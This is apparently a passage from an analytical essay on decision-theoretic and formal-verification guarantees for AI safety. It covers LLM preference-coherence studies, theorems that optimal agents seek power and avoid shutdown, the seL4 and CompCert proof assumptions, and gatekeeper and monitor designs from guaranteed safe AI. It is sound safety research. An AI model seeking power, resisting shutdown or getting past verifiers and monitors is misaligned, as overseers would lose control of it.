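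When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have neat, similar rankings. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual ones. This casts some doubt on the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found, since they also pooled answers over the two orders. The models' choices were still not random. Seven principles allow 5,040 rankings but about 2.1 million patterns of answers, so coin flips would form a ranking only about 0.24% of the time, while the models' answers did so 60% of the time. Wasson and colleagues also ran all five models without reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

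Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the earlier findings more directly. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard, and larger models were not consistently better. Reasoning usually helped:

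| Model | Sequences with no reversal, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

A single small dip makes a sequence fail the test, but a sequence passes if the model's choices never change. A model can therefore score well by ignoring the improvements, and the average curve for Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, was notably flat. When Ajayi and colleagues showed models two versions of the same outcome, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. Most models therefore order outcomes roughly consistently, but not as exactly as a utility function requires.

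*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested whether models satisfy all four axioms of the theorem that Li formalized. The continuity test, for example, offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of 5 percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the certain $20 to the gamble and never switched back. Reasoning models satisfied the axioms more often than models without reasoning. But the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximize its money, so passing them shows that it can follow a rule consistent with the axioms. This is weaker evidence about how it behaves without such an instruction.

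Even a coherent set of choices may have little to do with what a model works toward. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal to try hard produced the better work 76.8% of the time.

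The models may have given little weight to a promise from an imaginary sponsor, but their work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so they did respond to some promises. The result is a problem for theorems about agents that act to maximize their utility. A utility function summarizes many of these models' forced-choice answers fairly well, but it is much less clear that it describes what drives their behavior. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest, and the gains from reasoning suggest that later models may come closer to satisfying the axioms.

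### Power-seeking by optimal agents

Some idealized theorems describe dangers instead of guaranteeing safety. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If the four states get random rewards from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal three times out of four. With 99 other states, staying on would be optimal 99% of the time.

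*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves more general results of this kind for finite Markov decision processes, which are models with a finite list of states, actions that move the agent between them, and rewards. In many such models, the optimal policy for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. However, an appendix gives an example in which the action that leads to more power is not the one more likely to be optimal.

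These theorems concern policies that are optimal for their reward function, but trained networks rarely have optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that the argument does not require perfect optimization. It extends the results to a wide range of decision-making procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

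A larger gap remains between the reward that developers use in training and what the trained system pursues. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". If a network learns habits that earned reward during training but does not aim at reward itself, the theorem does not apply.

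The claim about "most reward functions" is also weaker than it sounds, because developers don't choose reward functions at random. In the four-state example, a developer can give shutdown the highest reward, and the optimal agent will then shut down. The theorem is a good reason to check a system for power-seeking, but it can't replace the check. In a preliminary check, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models generally gave lower utility to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions.

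### Theorems as guides to research

The best defense of idealized theorems is that they may have uses besides certifying a system. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom assumes that the electron moves in fixed orbits. No electron does, but the model still predicts the main wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Some philosophers argue that it also explains them, even though physicists can't turn it into the correct theory by adding back a few details.

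The off-switch game is useful in a similar way. The theorem shows that uncertainty about what people want can keep a robot from resisting shutdown. Before anyone analyzed the game, a designer might have thought that the only way to do this was to program the robot to obey. The version in which the human makes mistakes shows what could go wrong and gives researchers a quantity to measure, and Carey's example shows them which premise to distrust.

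Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, defend decision theory similarly, with experiments. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and separately asked them to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers they estimated the penalty each model implicitly assigned to a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. These estimated penalties, combined with the model's own probabilities, reproduced 61% to 82% of its decisions. The penalties that the models reported when asked reproduced only 24% to 60%.

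None of the four models was perfectly rational, but the idealized description was still useful for prediction. Yamin and colleagues used it to predict how much a model's decisions would improve if a prompt specified which costs to use, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvements. Their predictions for the effect of giving the model accurate probabilities had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual effect. This failure led them to find that a prompt intended to correct a model's beliefs had also changed the costs the model appeared to apply.

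Certifying a system requires more than this. The theorem must still hold under realistic departures from its premises, as the threshold for e allows, and someone must show that the system stays within those limits. For the off-switch game, this would mean measuring how often supervisors wrongly permit or block an action, including actions they find hard to understand. It would also mean knowing how uncertain the robot is about u, but today's language models have no explicit probabilities over u to inspect.

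## From a proved program to a running system

Engineers had to connect proofs to real systems long before AI safety researchers did. They have proved theorems about operating systems, compilers and network protocols, and other people have then tested and attacked that software. The results are the best available evidence of where a machine-checked guarantee is likely to fail.

### Bridging assumptions and the trusted base

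Suppose an engineer writes the water tank's controller in C, proves that the program keeps the level at or below 10, and installs it on a small computer beside the tank. The argument that the real tank is safe needs a theorem and a link:

- **Theorem:** every behavior that the formal model allows is safe.
- **Link:** every behavior of the real tank corresponds to one that the model allows.

A behavior is a whole run, such as the tank's level at every minute. M is the set of behaviors the model allows, S is the set of safe behaviors, R is the set of real behaviors, and α translates a real behavior into the model's terms. The theorem is M ⊆ S, and the link between the model and the tank is α(R) ⊆ M. Together they give α(R) ⊆ S, so the real tank is safe. The model may also allow behaviors that the tank never shows.

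The kernel checks only the theorem. The link consists of bridging assumptions, the claims about what each part of the model stands for. The tank needs at least four:

| In the model | In the pump room | How the link could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The variable `level` | The depth of the water | The float in the gauge sticks |
| The C program | The machine code on the computer | The compiler has a bug |
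| One machine instruction | What the processor does | A power dip corrupts the memory |
| "Remove 1 unit" | What the pump does | A clogged pipe lets out only 0.6 |

These assumptions belong to the trusted base, along with the checker, the axioms and the definitions. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on it, so even a buggy compiler can be part of the trusted base.

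Engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving a link instead of assuming it. If they use a compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves like the C program, the tank's guarantee no longer depends on an unproved claim about the compiler. It does depend on the assumptions of the compiler's proof, including its model of the processor's instructions.

### Fetzer's argument

A dispute over whether any of this can work began in 1979, when Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. The philosopher James Fetzer continued it with a different argument in *Program verification* (1988). Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

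1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises. It can establish a claim about the world only if someone already knows that the premises are true of the world.
2. An algorithm is a logical structure. People can stipulate that an abstract machine executes every instruction perfectly, and then prove what the algorithm does on that machine.
3. A running program is part of a physical machine. It makes voltages change and pumps turn, and what it causes depends on the chip, the wiring and the power supply.
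4. People can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, which never makes the answer certain.
5. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer concluded that verification cannot be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, calling this "not even a theoretical possibility". He is right if a guarantee has to be certain. But the same argument applies to every calculation an engineer makes about a bridge, so it is no reason to think proofs about programs are less useful than those calculations.

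Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, had raised a different problem three years earlier in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). A program deals with the world through a model of it, and its specification uses the same model. A proof can show that the program meets the specification, but it doesn't check whether the model fits the world. Smith's example is an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar detected the rising moon. A program can raise this kind of false alarm even if it is correct relative to its model, because the model may include missiles but not the moon.

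Smith's problem would remain even if every chip worked perfectly. A tank computer that executes each instruction correctly still lets the tank overflow in a storm, because the model assumes the disturbance never exceeds 1 unit. His argument is the more troubling one for AI safety because manufacturers test chips against a detailed description of what each instruction should do, but nobody has a comparable description of everything an AI agent might affect.

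### Replies to Fetzer

In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) says that the claim that program verification is impossible has a two-line refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is a statement that is always true, one step of logic proves that the program meets it, even when the program is running on real hardware. This refutes the literal claim, but because the specification is vacuous, the proof gives the owner of a tank no assurance about how the tank will behave.

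Another objection challenges the division between abstract programs and physical machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes James Moor's view that this division is a practical convenience and that every program has some physical form, even if only ink on paper. Fetzer could accept this and keep most of his argument, because a proof about the printed instructions would still not show that a particular chip will carry them out.

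Paulson (2025) gives a better reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Physicists also prove theorems about idealized models, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who believes verification makes testing unnecessary. Every simplifying assumption has to be dealt with, but not necessarily by proof.

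Paulson thinks more highly of a 1989 critique by his colleague Avra Cohn. Cohn had worked on proofs about Viper, a British microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and objected to publicity that exaggerated what those proofs covered. This complaint has held up better than Fetzer's because it concerns exaggerated claims about a proof, which people can fix by claiming less.

Tests alone are not enough either. Most physical systems respond fairly smoothly to small changes, so a driver who takes a car around the block learns something about how it will handle a hill. Software does not have to respond smoothly, and Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Proofs and tests are complementary because proofs can cover every input to a model, while tests can show whether the real system behaves like the model on the inputs tried.

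Engineers can also bring compilers and hardware inside the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a proof that the machine code of seL4, the core of an operating system, correctly implements its C code. The link from chip to C program then splits in two:

- Every behavior of the machine code, according to a model of the processor's instructions, corresponds to a behavior of the C program. This part has a proof.
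- Every behavior of the physical chip corresponds to one that the instruction model allows. This part is still an assumption.

Someone could also prove that the chip's circuit design implements the instructions, which would leave an assumption about transistors. Each step down usually replaces an assumption about one product with one that many products share and many people have tested. But some assumption about a physical object always remains. Fetzer was right about this, and people who verify software say the same. A blog post by egdaylight says, more carefully than Fetzer did, that program verification can at best be about mathematical models of the engineered system.

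### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) It has about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers used Isabelle to prove that the code does what its specification says for every input. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they take for granted:

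| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 handwritten lines, in the ARM version, are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles the processor's caches and address tables correctly |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel and put it in a correct starting state |
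| Virtual memory | The developers found every condition needed for memory to behave as the model says |
| Direct memory access | No device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory without going through the processor |
| Side channels | The model includes every route by which information can leak (needed only for the proof that secrets stay secret) |

The developers also assume that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the assumptions in the table much more likely to cause trouble. The compiler is not in the table because, on some processors and with the right settings, automatic tools check its output.

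The side-channel assumption is known to be false. A program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes, and the model has no timing channels. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only leaks that the model can represent. The assumption is an essential idealization, in the sense used for the tank's disturbance limit, when an attacker can measure how long operations take.

A buyer may overlook the assumption about direct memory access. Many network cards and disks write to memory directly, and a faulty driver could make one of them overwrite the kernel. If a company adds such a driver without a proof that it is correct, seL4's guarantee no longer holds, even though the company is still running the verified code.

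seL4's developers argue that the list is a strength, because a person who wants to trust the system can study a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. This is convincing, provided that someone does study them. The developers review the unproved low-level code by hand. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that they also test the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the configurations that it doesn't cover, and the kernel's performance. They even run tests on verified code to confirm that its interface is what they intended, which is a question of validation that no proof could settle.

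### Where testers found bugs

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it against ordinary compilers. Their tool generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and checked whether the resulting programs gave different answers. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

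CompCert had some of these bugs, but they were in parts the proof did not cover, such as the early stages that read the C code. After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no wrong-code errors in the verified stages, though they found errors in the corresponding stages of every other compiler they tested.

They also found a fault where CompCert's model of the processor differed from the real chip. One PowerPC instruction contains a number that must fit in 16 bits, but the model did not include this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that was correct in the model and impossible on the chip. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected these instructions, so they did no harm. CompCert's developers had relied on this check, which made the assembler part of the trusted base.

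Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) carried out a similar study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to act together, for example by keeping matching copies of the same data. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they report 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
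|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Chapar's copies of the data could become inconsistent if the network delivered a packet twice |
| Specifications | 3 | IronFleet's specification did not ensure that the system would carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 2 | An interruption could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
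| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The duplicated packet violated a bridging assumption. The proof assumed that each message arrives at most once, but real networks sometimes deliver a packet twice, and the connecting code did not filter out the copy. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for errors in the protocols, so the zero in the last row is good evidence for the proofs. However, the proofs do not protect a user's data from the 16 errors found elsewhere.

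A proof about the right protocol can still miss a flaw, as happened with the WPA2 handshake, in which a device and a Wi-Fi router agree on an encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall the same key, which reset a counter that should never repeat and could let the attacker decrypt messages. The theorem is still true because the attacker never learns the key, but the proof left out the step in which a device installs the key and starts to use it.

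kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified Lean version of zlib, a widely used program for compressing data. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. A passage quoted on jmason.ie under the same title (2026) reports 105 million runs without a memory error in the application's own code. But the fuzzing found two bugs outside what the proofs cover. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses.

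In these cases, testers found many errors, almost all of them just outside what the proofs covered. Paulson draws the same conclusion about verified code. But there are only a few such studies, and testers find mainly what they look for. The flaw in WPA2, for example, went unreported for 12 years after the proof.

### Proofs about 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, proofs on this scale took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used software.

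To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a small entry point that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible strings. There are about 10²⁴ strings of just 10 bytes, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a theorem about every string up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems cover 239 entry points. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).

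The theorems are about compiled machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

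According to OpenNET, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Finding such bugs is useful even if the formal model is inaccurate, because anyone can confirm a bug by running the real program on the input that triggers it. Running a program on one input can't show that it has no bugs, so that claim depends on the whole trusted base.

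Anthropic's limitations come down mostly to the difference between the modeled computer and the ones people use:

- **The processor and standard library.** Anthropic concedes that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load glibc, the usual Linux version of the standard C library, when the program starts. The proofs are about RISC-V programs with a different C library, musl, built in.
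- **The operating system.** The proofs use a model of how Linux behaves, with a fixed memory budget and one thread, so that the program never does two things at once.
- **The entry points.** A browser or mail server may call functions that the fuzz test never calls, or call the same functions in a different order.
- **The property.** A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would exit normally. Unless an assertion ruled this out, it would satisfy the theorem.

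The mismatch between processors is serious because compiling the same C code for x86 produces different instructions, and none of the 239 theorems covers them. The proofs are still some evidence about the x86 version, since many memory errors are in the C code and would appear on both processors. But a compiler may treat faulty C code differently when compiling for different processors. A user who wants a guarantee for x86 needs another proof.

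The limit on the property is easier to overcome, at least for software with a published standard. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the zlib code in Linux conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. That theorem would rule out the program that always returns an empty file.

### A proof for x86

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first step toward closing the gap between processors. Leip's team wrote a Lean model of x86 programs running on Linux and proved that a security property holds for a complete program that uses glibc, from the moment Linux starts the program until it exits. They believe this is the first published proof of its kind.

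x86 and glibc are much harder to reason about. Before a program reaches its own first line, glibc runs startup code that compares strings. The version it chose for the team's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's version on RISC-V has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

The theorem assumes that the processor matches the one on the team's development machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, that glibc has its default settings, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's startup, though it limits what the program can output in that case. glibc is built into the program, whereas most people load it separately.

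A proof about machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base, but it ties the guarantee to one compiled file and, in this case, to one processor model. A proof about C code applies more widely but requires trusting a compiler. Leip prefers machine code because proofs about it rule out more bugs and, in his team's view, it has a simpler formal model. This choice seems right for a program that a company compiles once and installs on identical machines. A machine-code proof is less useful to people who compile a library themselves, since they would need a new proof for each version.

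### Evidence for the link

When an AI system writes both the model and the proof, the link between the model and the real system can be the weakest part of the argument. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from SysMoBench, a benchmark that asks language models to describe real software in a formal language. Asked to describe how the data store Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, Claude essentially reproduced a specification from the appendix of the original paper on Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

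In the other example, about the coordination software ZooKeeper, servers vote for a leader, and when a server changes its vote, the program overwrites the old one. The formal model stored votes in a set and kept the old ones, so it could count votes that the program had discarded. Across the leading AI models tested, specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

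Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, recommend a mechanical translator, ideally one with its own correctness proof, over a language model. If a mechanical translator has a bug, fixing the faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. Differential fuzzing, a check that takes less work, feeds the same inputs to the formal model and the real program and compares the results, but it doesn't prove that they always agree.

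In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used this kind of testing on CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy its C functions into Lean line by line. One function calculates how many numbers are in a range. C's unsigned arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the Lean copy uses versions of addition and subtraction that wrap around too.

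Before trying to prove anything, the agents ran each copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that had not written the copy then reviewed it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering about 16% of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

This is much better evidence for a bridging assumption than a model's statement that the assumption holds. If 30,000 randomly chosen inputs all give matching results, the mismatch rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 1 in 10,000. But Andrews and Zhang point out that bugs tend to go unnoticed in unusual cases, such as a number one larger than the code was written to handle, and random inputs rarely include these. A correctness proof for a translator would cover them.

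### Reporting the proof and the link separately

Whatever evidence people have for the link, they should report it separately from the proof. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, do this well in a paper about controlling AI agents that search for security flaws. They distinguish two layers of confidence:

- **Kernel-checked derivation.** Lean has checked that the theorems follow from the definitions and assumptions in the file. A symbol in the paper marks each claim that has this support.
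- **Model-to-deployment transfer.** Applying a theorem to a deployed agent requires further assumptions, which the paper states.

A report on the tank could follow the same pattern. It would state that Lean has checked that the modeled level never exceeds 10. Under a separate heading, it would list what else the claim about the real tank depends on, namely the gauge, the compiler, the processor and the pump, with the evidence for each. A reader could then see that a new test of the pump changes the case for safety but not the theorem.

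An author's list of assumptions needs checking too. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a Lean verification of SP1, software that produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. The developers' announcement listed standard assumptions, such as the correctness of Lean's kernel and of their translation of the RISC-V specification, and less common ones about memory and lookup tables. The reviewer also went through the published code to catalog what it assumes and proves, starting with the axioms. For an AI safety proof, a reviewer would also have to look for assumptions that appear in neither the announcement nor the code, such as the claim that a variable named `harm` measures harm.

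## World models in guaranteed safe AI

The seL4 proofs depend on a model of a processor and its memory. To guarantee that an AI system won't cause harm, people need a model of whatever the system can affect, which may include a power grid, a river or a crowd. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building such models and proving safety relative to them. They think tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a serious flaw. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

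### The architecture and its certificate

In this design the AI system does not act on the world directly. In outline:

1. People write a safety specification and a world model.
2. The AI system proposes an output, such as a schedule for the power stations on a grid.
3. The verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the output meets the specification.
4. If the check succeeds, the output takes effect. Otherwise a simpler backup system runs the grid.
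5. During operation, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and hands control to the backup if they disagree.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, calls the checkpoint in step 3 a gatekeeper. He explains it in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an early 2025 post by his co-author Nora Ammann. The AI system must supply a proof with each solution, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, which takes little compute.

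A common objection is that nobody can usefully verify a neural network with billions of parameters. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes this argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the guarantee does not concern the network. This reply works well when the output is a complete object, such as a schedule or a program. It is weaker for a household robot, one of the paper's own examples, because the network keeps choosing new actions and the gatekeeper has to check each one in time.

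The verifier's certificate can take this form:

For every m in M, Prₘ(π violates S) ≤ ε.

Here π is the policy (the rule the system follows when it acts), S is the safety specification, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. Each m is one mathematical description of how the world responds, and M is the set of descriptions that the certificate covers.

Applying the certificate to the world requires assuming that the real process w is in M. If it is, the certificate's bound applies to w, and the real risk is at most ε. The verifier can check the certificate, but it can't establish that w is in M. A proof about software also depends on its model matching the real system, but here the model includes probabilities.

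For example, suppose the tank's disturbance can take any value on a stormy day but never exceeds 1 on other days. Nobody knows the daily chance of a storm, but the modelers are confident that it is at most 0.001. M then has a member for each combination of a daily storm chance from 0 to 0.001 and a permitted pattern of disturbances. By the tank theorem, the tank can overflow only if there is a storm. For every member of M, the chance of at least one storm in ten days is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so ε is 0.01 for a ten-day run. If the real chance of a storm is 0.005 a day, w is outside M. The real risk of an overflow during the ten days could then be almost 5%, though the proof would still be valid.

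M includes the possibility of a storm without giving it a probability. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and it requires the proof to cover the worst possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a distribution over world models, which gives each model a weight. A certificate that limits only the average risk across these models is weaker than one that covers the worst case. If a model with a weight of 99% predicts no danger and a model with a weight of 1% predicts certain disaster, the average risk is only 1%.

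### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model | What it could be for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old pump records |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next level |
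| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people wrote | A program that proposes models of rain and pumping, which hydrologists compare with their own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations derived from fluid mechanics |
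| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never orders more water when the gauge reads above 8" |

The top of the scale is a little misleading. The level 5 guarantee holds in any weather because it covers only the controller's orders, not the water. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, people can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and many safety specifications concern outcomes. A guarantee about the water itself can reach level 4 at most.

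A Level 4 model would take an immense amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, just as scientists model a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. When a system is too complex for people to model by hand, language models could write the causal models as readable programs for experts to audit. Designers can also mix levels, for example by using a strong model of the sensors and a weaker one of the people nearby.

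Verifiers have a separate scale from 0 to 10, where level 9 is a proof that the risk is at most ε. A high score on one scale does not make up for a low score on the other. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator proves something only about a neural network's predictions.

### Over-approximating the tank

A world model can be true without being exact. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows every behavior the real system can show, and usually more. The tank's limit on disturbances works this way, because a limit of 1 still covers the real disturbances if they never exceed 0.6.

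Suppose the modelers raise the limit on rain to 1.5 units a minute to allow for heavy rain. The model then allows rain to fall at that rate forever. The pump removes only 1 unit a minute, so no threshold can keep the level at or below 10, just as with steady rain of 1.01 units a minute.

The failure is informative, because it identifies a specific run that ends in an overflow. The owner could respond in either of these ways:

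- **Buy a stronger pump.** If the pump removes 1.5 units a minute, a threshold of 7.5 works. From 7.5 or below, the next level is at most 7.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 10. From above 7.5, it is at most 10 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 10.
- **Narrow the model.** Suppose heavy rain never lasts more than four minutes, and at least an hour follows in which nothing adds water except the controller. With a threshold of 6 and a starting level of at most 7, the level is never above 7 when a storm begins. The first minute can take it to 6 + 1 + 1.5 = 8.5, and each of the next three adds at most 0.5, so it peaks at 10.

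The narrower model saves the price of a pump, but someone has to defend the claim about storms.

A very wide model can lead to a system that is safe but useless. The owner could handle disturbances of up to 9 by installing a pump that removes 9 units a minute and setting the threshold to 0, so that the controller adds water only when the tank is empty. The level would never exceed 10, but the tank would be of little use for storing water.

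### Simplified models and missing data

In a 2024 essay that Ammann's post quotes, Andrew Dickson argues that any proof will be about a severely simplified picture of the world. Ammann replies that a simplified model can still be sound, which is right but only for some simplifications. A model that ignores leaks is unsound because it excludes outcomes that can happen. Letting leaks remove anything from 0 to 1 unit keeps the model simple and may cover those outcomes.

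Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The hardest thing to simulate was the ball's contact with the soft rubber of the bat, which the simulation represented with three extra springs. The robot learned to beat most humans. But Ammann acknowledges that the springs have no certified error bound, so the example shows that a rough model can be useful without showing that anyone knows how to make such a model sound.

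Dickson also objects that a proof about the world would need detailed data about its starting state. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need such data. The tank theorem supports this, since it requires only that the starting level be at most 10. This bound is enough because the pump counteracts the disturbances. In a chaotic system, small differences grow. If an uncertainty of 1 millimeter doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometer after 20 seconds, and a sound model has to allow for that whole range. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for domains that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

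Dickson cites the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars to show how software differs from physical systems. Engineers verified properties of the onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. Ammann responds mainly by predicting that AI will help people build formal models of more complex physical systems. Omohundro adds that every engineering field already relies on simplified models, such as the design rules that chip makers follow. Chips are a favorable case, however, because people design them to be predictable, which isn't true of rivers or epidemics.

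### Can anyone prove that DNA is safe?

The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed safety proofs for machines that synthesize DNA. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that each sequence is harmless to humans, which he says would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and an accurate model would also need quantum chemistry.

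In the comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that the proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This defends that proposal well, because checking a sequence against a list requires no knowledge of biology, but it does not defend *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro wrote with Dalrymple and others. One of that paper's examples is an AI agent that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease.

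Ammann suggests an over-approximation for one of these harder tasks. To guarantee that a virus can't infect a person, scientists would model whether each possible pair of a viral protein and a human cell-surface protein could let the virus into a cell. If no pair could, the virus is not infectious. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

This reduction is clever because it replaces a simulation of a whole body with many simulations of a tiny patch of cell membrane. But it is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the model detects every way into the cell. It also covers only human infection, so it would miss a toxin that damages cells from the outside or a plant virus that destroys crops. Ammann concedes that the wider defense system that includes this check is beyond current technology.

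In another comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and asks for a demonstration project. That criticism seems too strong for aviation and railways, where engineers already use formal models, but about right for molecular biology today.

### Monitors and short horizons

A run-time monitor may detect that the world model is wrong. The certificate's guarantee holds if w is in M, and the monitor checks for evidence that it isn't, so monitoring is useful even when the proof is flawless. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but overlooks this condition when he says in the same comment that it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

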